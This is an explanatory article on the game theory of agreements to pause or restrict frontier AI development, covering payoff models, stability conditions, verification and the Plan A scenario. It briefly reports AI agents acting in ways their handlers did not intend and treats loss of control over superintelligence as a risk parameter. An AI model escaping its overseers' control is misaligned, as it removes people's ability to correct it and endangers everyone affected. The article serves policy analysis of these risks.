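# Why Agreements to Restrict AI Development Hold or Break Down

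## What an AI restriction is and what makes it stable

An AI restriction is a limit on developing, holding or spreading artificial intelligence above a stated capability or scale. States may agree to such a limit, companies may adopt one, or a strong party may impose one on weaker parties. The limit can apply to what a system can do, to the amount of calculation used to train it, or to the compute it depends on (chips, data centres and electricity). Most proposals concern frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) and superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every domain). A restriction is stable if each party does better by keeping it than by breaking it, provided the others keep it too.

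In March 2023, more than a thousand researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* recounts that in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI themselves asked for regulation to slow the training of new models, after AI agents had acted in ways their handlers did not intend.

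The United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, have no binding treaty on the pace of AI development. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek reprint of a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Robert Trager (2026) sees little hope of one for now. President Trump said in November 2026 that he and Xi Jinping would set "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports no details of their content, timing or application.

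### Pausing the leaders and keeping others out

A mutual pause is a restriction under which all the leading AI powers stop advancing the frontier, so it has to restrain only those who could advance it. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* describes a moderate version, a coordinated slowdown that begins when agreed risk thresholds are crossed and that the few capable developers verify among themselves. More than two dozen researchers have proposed a stricter version, which two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, explained to Nautilus. Frontier training would stop for perhaps ten years, and chip makers would replace chips that can train new models with "inference-only" chips, which run existing models efficiently but are of no practical use for training. Very few companies control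 the main steps of chip production, so even a worldwide pause would have to restrain only a few parties.

Non-proliferation is a different arrangement, in which some party already has the capability, or soon will, and everyone else is to go without it. The parties to restrain are an open-ended group that includes other states, other companies, criminal groups, and anyone who might steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system). The holder must not sell, publish or lose what it has, but it may keep advancing. A non-proliferation equilibrium exists when AI above the limit does not spread because no party would gain by changing its own conduct alone, whether by sharing such AI or by building it.

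The bargain is lopsided, so the holder usually has to offer something in return. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, sketched one such offer in 2024 in *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*. Once it was clear that the United States and its allies would reach superintelligence first, they would offer China and other adversaries a guarantee of noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for a regime of non-proliferation and safety norms. His precedent is the nuclear deal of help with civilian power in exchange for a promise not to build weapons, backed by American military strength.

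The two arrangements overlap in practice. When leaders pause, everyone behind them has time to catch up, so a long pause also needs some way to keep followers below the limit. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) study AI chips with a built-in processor that could prove or limit what each chip does. They accept that most policy goals would need some assurance that all relevant actors worldwide follow the norms.

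### Nash equilibrium and one changed payoff

The idea of stability used here comes from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each party, where no party can gain by changing only its own choice, though the outcome can be bad for everybody.

Suppose two AI powers, A and B, are under a mutual pause. Each can keep the pause or race. The numbers below are each party's payoffs, with higher numbers for results it prefers.

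| | B keeps the pause | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the pause** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 12 |
| **A races** | A gets 12, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B keeps the pause, A gets 10 by keeping it and 12 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by keeping the pause and 1 by racing. So A prefers to race whatever B does, and B reasons the same way about A. Both race and each ends with 1, though each could have had 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual racing is its only Nash equilibrium. Defection, which means breaking a restriction while others still keep it, always leaves a side better off. Even perfect confidence that B will keep the pause would not stop A from racing, because A would get 12 instead of 10.

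If the payoff for racing alone drops from 12 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, A prefers to keep the pause when B keeps it (10 against 2), but still prefers to race when B races (1 against 0). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. The game has two Nash equilibria, one in which both keep the pause and one in which both race.

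The changed table uses the payoffs that Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give for a race to superintelligence, which they call a "trust dilemma". (Their own table has to be read with the column player's number first.) They give racing alone such a low payoff because of the racers' own premise that superintelligence would let its owner defeat even a nuclear power. Rivals who see such a weapon coming have reason to attack the data centres before the work is finished. If the developer loses control of the system, the developer faces the same overwhelming force. Even if the developer keeps control, a few people inside the winning state have power over everyone else in it, which in the American case would endanger the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

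That argument shows that the danger and the prize grow together, but not how large either is. A government that thinks it can avoid war and keep control of its system will again put the prize at about 12 in the table, and much of the disagreement about whether a pause could hold is about this number.

The stag hunt also leaves open how sure each side must be of the other. Let *p* be the probability, in A's judgement, that B keeps the pause. Keeping the pause is worth 10*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Keeping the pause is therefore better for A if *p* is above one in nine, about 11%. Katzke and Futerman infer from the wide gap between the good and the bad equilibrium that verification, or checking that the other party is complying, could be far from perfect and still support an agreement. This inference depends heavily on the low payoff for racing alone.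 If that payoff rises from 2 to 9, the game is still a stag hunt, but A needs *p* to be above one half. Wagman (2026) states the same condition in policy terms in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, arguing that restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is also constrained.

Mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when a pause would also be stable. Two powers that are already racing can both know that they would be better off under a pause, but neither gains by stopping alone. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers defeat by China as bad as losing control, so it builds. If it had put the chance of a Chinese project below 10%, it would have held back, with the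 same technology and the same fears. A proof that a pause would be stable therefore applies only after the parties have reached the pause, and doesn't show how they could get there from a race.

### Joining, complying and recovering

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two powers or blocs to separate three questions about AI agreements: whether parties will join, whether they will comply once they have joined, and whether the agreement can recover after a shock. Much of the argument about these agreements conflates the three, even though an agreement can do well on one and badly on another.

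The table above is about compliance. In their model, too, members comply when the expected gain from a secret violation is smaller than the value of continuing as before. That comparison depends on the value of winning, the risk of catastrophe and the violator's odds in the race that follows.

Joining is harder because the parties start from unequal positions. A power that is far ahead may expect to win without an agreement, so it may refuse terms that would have held between equals. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the trailing power could make concessions until the leader prefers to sign, but the trailing power may also refuse. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a deal that puts it permanently in second place, and the Australian Institute of International Affairs doubts that Beijing would pause while American firms held a lead. Perfect inspection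 would not remove either objection, because neither is about cheating.

Recovery is an agreement's ability to survive a problem, such as a flaw in the detection system or a small violation found by inspectors. Aarne and Petrie think that an agreement can recover if the violation has not given anyone too large an advantage. However, the discovery of one secret data centre could make the other parties wonder how many more are hidden, and the offender may have to accept more intrusive inspections for a time before they trust it again. Their model cannot be used to estimate how often recovery would succeed, because it assumes that the agreement ends with the first detected defection. They acknowledge that real conduct ranges from refusing a single inspection to training a forbidden model in secret.

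The stag hunt suggests, roughly, that an agreement is more resilient when its parties need less confidence in each other to cooperate. Bad news lowers that confidence, *p*. Parties that need only 11% can keep cooperating through a good deal of bad news, while parties that need 50% may return to racing over an incident that turns out to be minor. Katzke and Futerman expect trust to reinforce itself as states watch one another observe a treaty. Distrust could reinforce itself in the same way, and they give no reason to think it would do so more slowly.

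### The claim that no agreement can hold

Aschenbrenner calls it "fanciful" to hope for a stable treaty between rivals when superintelligence is near. He argues that governments that take AI seriously enough to fear it will also understand that they might never recover from falling a few months behind. If the race is tight, he expects any arms control arrangement to be extremely unstable because "breakout", a defection that gains a decisive lead before the other parties can respond, is too easy.

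He supports this by comparing a pause just short of superintelligence to a world with almost no nuclear warheads. The reductions of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so there was little to gain by cheating. A side that built more could not have escaped retaliation, and a small state that built a few could not have overmatched either of them. With almost no warheads, there would be more to gain, since a crash programme could put one state far above the rest. He says fast technological change has the same effect, and cites the arms limits that followed the First World War, including the Washington Naval Treaty, as cases in which disarmament reduced stability.

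The claim rests on several premises, some of which he states more openly than others:

1. Superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals, including those with nuclear weapons.
2. A lead of months is enough, because AI systems that do AI research would quickly turn a small lead into a large one.
3. A treaty-breaker could run a crash programme in secret, and the others would not find it and respond in time.
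4. The rivals are close together, so that each could plausibly win and each could plausibly be overtaken.
5. Governments that understand both the prize and the danger will still give more weight to the prize, or to the fear that someone else will take it.

If any one of these is false, the claim fails or at least weakens considerably, and critics have already disputed some of them. One argument against a decisive advantage, which IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists, is that a nuclear state is hard to disarm, because its command systems can be cut off from outside networks and even a mostly successful attack could leave dozens of warheads ready for retaliation. Katzke and Futerman grant the advantage for the sake of argument, but deny that a government that put its own survival first would take the risks of seeking it.

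The last premise combines two motives that call for different remedies. One is fear that the other side will cheat (the low *p* in the stag hunt), which inspection can reduce directly. The other is the temptation to cheat (the payoff of 12 in the prisoner's dilemma), which inspection reduces only if it reveals cheating early enough for the other side to act. The argument therefore depends more on the premise about secrecy than its place in the list suggests.

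Aschenbrenner's pessimism applies to a close race and to the early phase around superintelligence. He rejects a mutual pause but endorses keeping others out. He thinks non-proliferation could work if led by a coalition that is securely ahead, perhaps by two years.

### What a failed agreement costs

An unstable agreement may leave some parties worse off than no agreement would. If it collapses and the AI race resumes, the parties that took the agreement most seriously may be further behind than they were before it.

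OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes a mild case of the second problem. In September 2026 the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories held to comparable standards. It wants shared standards so that cautious companies are not put at a disadvantage. OpenAI stands to gain from standards that bind its rivals, and it does not say how large the cost was. A state that kept to a pause after its rival had secretly abandoned it would face the same problem with far more at stake.

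A country that leads in AI and slows its own development would not necessarily lose its whole lead, because its rivals would have less to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not follow American work closely. On this estimate, limits on American laboratories' computing power, or on their use of AI to automate research, would reduce the US lead but probably not eliminate it. But the estimate concerns an open slowdown by the leader, so it is less reassuring for a party that is already behind, or for one whose rival has stopped copying and is running its own secret programme.

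If an agreement collapses, the race that follows may also be faster than the one before it. Aarne and Petrie point out that under an agreement that only checks what members do with their chips, members still own large amounts of unrestricted computing capacity, a compute overhang that they could turn to forbidden work at once. If they keep building data centres for permitted uses during a pause of several years, they will have more computing power when the race resumes than when it stopped.

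## When keeping the agreement pays better than breaking it

A government considering cheating has to compare the agreement with the race that would follow. Aarne and Petrie express this comparison as a single inequality. They imagine two equally strong powers already in an agreement. Each can keep it or violate it in secret, for example by training a forbidden model. Once the other side discovers a violation, the agreement ends and both race without limits.

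### The stability condition

Aarne and Petrie give continued compliance a value of 1 for each side and measure everything else against it. Three other quantities matter:

- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe. If U(W) is 1.5, a government values victory half as much again as the agreement.
- P(doom) is the probability that an unrestricted race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as loss of control over AI, a war between the racers or disastrous misuse.
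- P(W | D) is the probability that a party wins the race, given that it was the first to defect. It is close to one half if the rival notices at once, and it rises with the length of the defector's head start.

Defeat and catastrophe both count as 0. A defector therefore gains only if the race does not end in catastrophe and it also wins. Multiplying the three quantities gives the average value of defecting, and the agreement is stable when that value is below the value of compliance:

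U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1

In Aarne and Petrie's main example, U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 0.1. The first two factors come to 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, so the agreement is stable as long as P(W | D) is below 1 ÷ 1.35, or 0.74. A party benefits from defecting only if it puts its odds of winning at about three to one or better. Aarne and Petrie think that chips able to report on their own use could expose a violation early enough to make such odds very unlikely.

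The result is less certain than it appears because both inputs are rough estimates. A government that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount would put U(W) between 2 and 10, depending on how much it already expected to have under the agreement. One that cared only about keeping its present position would put it near 1. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a reasonable balance, without evidence about any particular government. They start their estimate of P(doom) from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They double this because the respondents allowed for possible coordination between countries, and probably left out lesser catastrophes such as a great-power war. They add that governments with no fear of AI would not be negotiating. That is fair for the governments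 that sign, but their successors, who have to keep the agreement, may be less afraid.

The table shows the highest P(W | D) at which the agreement is still stable, for several values of the other two quantities.

| | P(doom) = 0.05 | P(doom) = 0.1 | P(doom) = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U(W) = 1.5** | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| **U(W) = 2** | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| **U(W) = 4** | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

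Doubling the risk from 5% to 10% barely changes the limit, but raising the prize from 1.5 to 2 lowers it from 0.74 to 0.56. The bottom row is the most worrying because, between equal powers, even immediate detection only lowers the defector's odds to about 0.5. If the limit is below 0.5, no inspection system could make the agreement stable by itself. With a prize of 4, P(doom) would have to be above 0.5 to raise the limit past that point.

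The design of the agreement also affects P(W | D). If inspectors only monitor chips, the rival can still use all of its chips and respond quickly to cheating. If the chips themselves block forbidden work, cheating is harder, but a state that gets around the block will race against a rival whose chips are still restricted. Aarne and Petrie conclude that blocking could therefore be less stable than monitoring, even though it is technically stronger. A state that had to tamper with chips by hand would gain only slowly, so they worry most about a software flaw that would unlock large numbers of chips at once.

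### An error in the published threshold

If P(doom) is high enough, a party does better by keeping the agreement, even if it is certain to win by defecting. Setting P(W | D) to 1 turns the condition into U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1, which rearranges to P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W). Aarne and Petrie incorrectly print the threshold as 1/U(W), which matches the correct value only when U(W) is 2.

With U(W) at 1.5, the correct threshold is 0.33 and the printed one is 0.67, so the printed version makes agreements look less stable than they are. For large prizes, it makes them look more stable than they are. With U(W) at 4, the correct threshold is 0.75 and the printed one is 0.25. A reader using the printed version would think that a risk of 0.3 ruled out cheating, but a defector with even odds would expect 4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.4, well above the value of compliance. The mistake doesn't affect the limit of 0.74,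 because that follows from the inequality itself.

Even the corrected threshold is probably too optimistic. As Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, a defector with a very long lead could give up part of it to work more carefully, which would lower P(doom). Suppose the prize is 1.5, P(doom) is 0.4 and the defector has a 90% chance of winning. Cheating is then worth 0.81, and the agreement holds. If the defector can use its lead to halve P(doom) to 0.2, cheating is worth 1.08, and the agreement fails. A long lead therefore makes cheating more attractive both by improving the defector's odds of winning and by letting it race more safely.

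### Whether a leader would sign

A party that is ahead makes the same comparison before it joins, but with a better chance of winning. With a prize of 1.5, a risk of 0.1 and an 80% chance of winning, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, so the leader refuses an agreement worth 1. Aarne and Petrie write that joining may still suit a leader with an 80% chance, given plausible values. This is true for some values but not for those in their own example, where the prize would have to be below about 1.39 or the risk above about 0.17.

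The laggard has much more to gain from an agreement, since racing is worth only 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 to it. It can therefore offer the leader better terms, perhaps by accepting a smaller share of the permitted computing power. If these concessions raise the agreement's value to the leader from 1 to 1.1, the leader signs. If the laggard loses as much as the leader gains, it still gets 0.9, more than three times what it could expect from a race.

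But the concession that brought the leader in also makes the laggard more willing to cheat later. Once the agreement is in force, the laggard compares cheating with a deal worth 0.9 instead of 1, so its limit on P(W | D) falls from 0.74 to 0.67. Salib's objection that China will not accept permanent second place implies that such a deal is really worth far less than 0.9 to the laggard.

### A frontrunner and a laggard

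Unequal powers are the main subject of a model by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been through peer review. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Their aim is to show that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, and they describe the situation with four variables:

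- The capability gap (Δ) is the frontrunner's lead in computing power, research and economic size. It is 0 when the two states are level.
- The winner's advantage (W) runs from 0, where the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of lost control (C) is the harm that an uncontrolled superintelligence would do to both states. A safe win is worth 1, so a C of 3 means a loss three times as large as that gain.
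- Technological uncertainty (σ) reflects how little anyone knows about what it takes to build superintelligence. When it is high, a lead says less about who will win.

Each state either races or pauses, which here means taking every precaution. If a racing state wins, its system has a 15% chance of escaping control. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on that scale.

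Four outcomes are possible. When the harm from losing control is high enough, both states pause. When it is low, both race, even if they agree that the race may ruin them. In between, there can be a trust problem, where each would pause if it were sure the other would too. If the lead is large, another possible outcome is that the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races, because cutting corners is the laggard's one chance to get ahead.

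The boundaries between these outcomes come from comparing what a state expects from pausing and from racing. The frontrunner keeps a pause that the laggard is also keeping if

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P_lose − 1

Here s is the chance that a racing winner stays in control (0.85), B is the speed advantage of racing against a state that has paused, equal to (1 − s)/σ, and P_lose is the frontrunner's chance of losing if both states behave alike. With W = 1, σ = 0.1 and a lead of 0.1, B is 1.5, the middle factor is 0.777 and P_lose is 0.269, so the right-hand side is 0.777 × 0.269 ÷ 0.15 − 1, or 0.39. The frontrunner keeps the pause if it thinks losing control would be at least 0.39 times as bad as a safe win would be good.

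The laggard's formula is the same except that its own chance of losing, 0.731, replaces the frontrunner's. Its threshold is 2.79, seven times as high. Whether the pause holds therefore depends on the laggard. The formulas give these thresholds for three sizes of lead, with W and σ unchanged:

| A state pauses if C is above: | No lead | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontrunner, if the laggard pauses** | 1.59 | 0.39 | any C |
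| **Laggard, if the frontrunner pauses** | 1.59 | 2.79 | 3.56 |
| **Frontrunner, if the laggard races** | 8.86 | 4.31 | 1.35 |
| **Laggard, if the frontrunner races** | 8.86 | 13.42 | 16.38 |

Suppose both governments put C at 5. If neither leads, each would pause if the other paused and race if the other raced, so they face a trust problem. If one leads by 0.2, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard's best reply is also to pause, so a mutual pause is the only stable outcome. If they put C at 2 instead, with the same lead, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races.

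A large lead can thus help a pause in Roussel and colleagues' model, while in Aarne and Petrie's it gives the leader a reason to stay out. Aarne and Petrie assume the agreement is worth the same to both sides, so the leader gives up its advantage by signing. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a mutual pause still ends with one state building superintelligence safely, and the frontrunner is still the likely winner. Their "moratorium" is closer to a slow race with full precautions. Their result has little bearing on a pause meant to prevent superintelligence altogether, or on how a laggard could be persuaded to let its rival win slowly.

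Two other changes make a mutual pause easier to sustain. When neither side has a lead, doubling the uncertainty to 0.2 lowers the threshold from 1.59 to 0.76, because a sprint is less likely to decide the outcome. Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 instead lowers it to 0.81.

All of these thresholds look low, since most people would consider human extinction far more than 1.59 times as bad as a geopolitical win is good. But the thresholds depend on a link between speed and danger. B contains the same 15% as the risk, so a state that accepts less risk also gains less speed. Even with no lead, a government that believed it could get the same speed advantage at a risk of only 2% would keep the pause only if C were above 18.4.

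Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the harm from an AI disaster, C in the model, as high. They cite the more than 30,000 signatures on the 2023 pause letter, a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit, and the AI safety institutes that followed. This is good evidence of rising concern but weak evidence about C, the figure that matters in the model, since worry about AI can grow without any government deciding that a disaster would outweigh victory. The poll is also American, and the model requires both powers to be afraid.

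### If the rival may race anyway

When a party would rather pause but its rival might not, its best choice depends on whether its own restraint would still make the world safer if the rival went ahead. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), it would not. In the paper's model, two countries are certain to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses a normal or an accelerated pace. If either accelerates, both bear the full cost of the added danger, *c*.

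The country that finishes first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. Countries moving at the same pace are equally likely to finish first, but a country at the normal pace has only a chance *x*, below 0.5, against one that accelerates. Accelerating against a restrained rival therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), before subtracting *c*, the expected harm to each country from the danger that acceleration creates. If *A* is 10, *B* is 4 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 1.2. If *c* is 1, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 2, mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual acceleration, because a country that holds back alone still faces the danger and lowers its own chance of finishing first.

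Roussel and colleagues reach a different result for very high costs because they assume the danger depends on which state wins. A frontrunner that pauses alone may still win, and if it does, the world is safe. The better assumption depends on the danger. A careful winner can avoid building an uncontrolled system, but one reckless power can start a war over AI, and the other's caution may do nothing to prevent it.

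Abraham and colleagues also study a race that lasts many rounds, with profits from ordinary AI in every round until AGI arrives. In this version, unlike the one-shot models, present profits can outweigh the danger when AGI is further off. With *c* still at 2, restraint is better by 0.8 in the round when AGI arrives. If an accelerating country earns 0.5 more than a restrained one in every round before that, and each country has to pick one pace and stick to it, restraint is stable only if the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is above about 38%. Restraint can last even when AGI is distant if countries can respond to each other's past conduct, for instance by accelerating permanently after a single violation. This requires mutual restraint to earn more in the meantime than mutual acceleration.

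Repeated interaction does not always make cooperation easier. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a game where cooperation brings the most economic growth but the stable outcome is mutual sabotage. Repeated rounds, AI-enabled "wonder weapons" and the option of a preemptive strike each made the rivalry worse. Cooperation on non-proliferation became possible only after Root added risks that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of the technology. Two RAND studies therefore differ on whether a long rivalry makes restraint easier, but in both a large shared danger favours cooperation.

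Better safety research does not rule out a harmful race either. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-seeking firms that continuously choose a speed between a full pause and a full race. In the model, both firms racing remains an equilibrium even if safety work can advance almost as fast as AI itself.

### How much winning is worth

Whether an agreement holds depends more on U(W) than on any other figure, and U(W) is an assumed input to the models. Katzke and Futerman's claim that the race is a trust dilemma (the stag hunt described earlier) is essentially a claim about U(W). They grant the racers' premise of a decisive military advantage and ask what else must be true if that premise holds.

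The advantage would have to arrive suddenly, because if AI improved a country's forces gradually, rivals would either keep up with projects of their own or see the danger in time to interfere. But a sudden leap leaves developers very little time to work out how to control the system, so they are most likely to lose control of it when the advantage would be largest. Katzke and Futerman add that a race makes this worse by moving people and money from control research to capabilities.

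Katzke and Futerman's argument is a strong reply to anyone who assumes both a huge prize and a small risk, but it does not show that the risk grows fast enough to cancel the prize. Under Aarne and Petrie's condition, if U(W) doubles from 1.5 to 3, P(doom) has to rise from 0.1 to 0.55 to keep the limit at 0.74. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so their argument cannot establish an increase of that size.

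Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, attack the prize itself. They doubt that there is a single step in AI progress at which the leader can dominate everyone one step behind. The leader may need to be many steps ahead, and several things make such a lead hard to get:

- Moving the frontier forward becomes more expensive with each step, while followers can learn from the leader's models.
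- AI companies cannot at present stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights, and will probably not be able to do so soon.
- Rivals who see themselves falling behind may sabotage the leader's data centres or attack them.
- Military strength has historically depended on large numbers of weapons, and slow progress in robotics may limit how fast AI can help to build them.

Aschenbrenner assumes that AI research done by AI would quickly widen a small lead, which would be a reason to break the agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a state dominates its rivals only if it stays in control of its AI, and that control is hardest to keep when progress is that fast. Their answer is convincing for a state that races recklessly, but less so for one with a large enough lead to slow down and still stay ahead. That kind of defector also weakens Aarne and Petrie's threshold.

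Weak security makes a mutual pause more stable but undermines non-proliferation. If rivals can steal whatever a cheat develops, secretly violating a pause brings only a short lead. Under non-proliferation, such theft is what the restriction is meant to prevent.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate their arguments with a series of payoff tables, starting with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. Catastrophic risk lowers the value of mutual racing to 1. This makes a race worse for both sides, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma because racing alone is still worth 4. They then lower that figure to 3 because they doubt that winning the race would bring a decisive advantage. Only this change ends the dilemma, and it makes racing against a restrained rival exactly as good as restraint, so a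 slightly larger prize would bring the dilemma back. They could have made a stronger case by applying the catastrophic risks to a lone racer as well, since a single reckless developer is enough to create many of them.

The size of the prize also determines what an agreement has to contain. Verification is enough in principle for a trust dilemma, but a prisoner's dilemma also requires penalties that change the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change them when national survival is at stake. If they are wrong about the payoffs and states do face a prisoner's dilemma, that doubt counts against their own conclusion that cooperation is achievable.

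### Defeat, extinction and disagreement about risk

Aarne and Petrie assign a value of 0 to both defeat and catastrophe, which makes conquest by a rival as bad as the end of humanity. They admit that this is unrealistic, since states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI, and they expect that correcting it would make defection somewhat more tempting. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also note that extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, but they take this as a further reason not to race.

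Both can be right, because the values of defeat and catastrophe can be separated by raising the first or lowering the second. With the prize at 1.5 and the risk at 0.1, raising the value of defeat from 0 to 0.3 lowers the limit on P(W | D) from 0.74 to 0.68. If defeat stays at 0 and catastrophe is worth −1, the limit rises to 0.81. If catastrophe is worth −5, cheating is not worthwhile even for a party that is certain to win.

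In the original numbers, catastrophe is only twice as bad as victory is good, since victory adds 0.5 relative to compliance and catastrophe subtracts 1. A government that thought catastrophe was 19 times as bad as victory is good would refuse to break the agreement at any risk of catastrophe above 5%, however good its chances of winning. The survey's median estimate of the risk is almost high enough to deter such a government.

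It is less clear that governments think this way. Katzke and Futerman recall that the physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind if the first atomic test ignited the atmosphere. Few governments have accepted that principle. A state concerned above all with its own survival may see defeat and extinction as equally final, as the United States does in Katzke and Futerman's example. It may then knowingly risk extinction to avoid a greater risk of defeat.

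Governments may also disagree about how large the danger is. Suppose that each values victory at 1.5, but one puts P(doom) at 0.3 and the other at 0.02. The worried government complies unless its chance of winning is above 0.95. The other's limit is 0.68, so the agreement breaks down if that government's chance of winning is any higher. The worried government may also abandon an agreement it would have been glad to keep if it suspects that its rival sees little danger. Abraham and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that both countries have the same information and see the same risks, and they expect cooperation only where the countries share that view and can check what each other is doing.

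Governments also do not always act in their country's long-term interests. Roussel and colleagues point to American presidential elections, which are held every four years and reward decisions that bring quick benefits. A leader who expects to leave office before any catastrophe may care more about a visible lead over China than about a danger that a successor would face.

Finally, the risk can change while an agreement is in force. If safety research during a pause lowers P(doom) from 0.3 to 0.05, the limit on P(W | D) falls from 0.95 to 0.70, and cheating becomes worthwhile at odds that were previously too low. Roussel and colleagues expect something similar in a race that unfolds over time, where pausing is rational only until further safety gains are worth less than getting ahead of the rival. The pause was meant to lower the risk, so its end need not be a failure if both sides make the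 safety gains together. But if one side makes them first and keeps them secret, it can race more safely than its rival knows.

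## How much time there is to detect and answer a violation

Whether cheating succeeds depends heavily on how long the other side takes to detect it and respond. The response window is the time a party has to act on a rival's secret advance before that advance becomes decisive. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how long this window would be for two AI powers under a mutual pause, and how much inspection would be needed to keep both compliant. Gan, an economist, offers the result as a test for agreements such as Plan A, a detailed scenario by a group of AI forecasters.

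### The five-year pause in Plan A

The AI Futures Project presents *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Gan's summary, they agree in 2029 not to race, stop AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035, and resume it in 2040. Each government declares its compute, and training takes place only in data centres that inspectors audit.

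Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan who speaks only for himself, explains the plan's reasoning. The two powers do not trust each other, so the deal has to be worthwhile even for a party that expects the other to cheat as much as it can. Under the plan, they take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to sites that the other side can audit. In the early 2030s they raise a shared ceiling on AI capability, together and at the same rate, and everyone in the world can use the resulting systems. After the pause begins, AI systems of top human ability work inside secured data centres on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people want.

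The forecasters estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and calculate that a project running on the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive strategic advantage. Astral Codex Ten gives this as one reason to finish the work within a decade or two. Another is that treaties lapse. Russia and the United States kept the START agreements going for decades, but New START ended in 2026.

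*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman's critique of the plan, points out that many essential systems do not yet exist, according to the plan's own assessment of verification. Friedman also argues that monitoring can reveal a violation but cannot give a state a reason to keep accepting the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. Gan's model is useful here because it covers both whether inspection deters cheating and whether each side still wants to pay for it.

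### How a follower catches a paused leader

Gan imagines a leader and a follower that is six months behind. An index of AI capability runs from 0, where AI can do machine learning engineering by itself, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader would take 18 months to go from 0 to 1 at full speed. In the main example, the leader pauses at 0.

The follower progresses through its own research, which speeds up as it acquires more compute and better AI, and through diffusion, meaning whatever it learns from the leader. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, Chinese developers now rely heavily on algorithms discovered in America and on distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the paper's model, diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month, so it is fast when the gap is wide and slows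 to almost nothing as the follower catches up.

If the leader stops and the follower's own research runs at a steady speed, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + u) / δ

months. Here δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes in a month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops. A follower that depends mostly on diffusion runs out of things to copy, so a six-month lead can give the leader much more than six months of safety.

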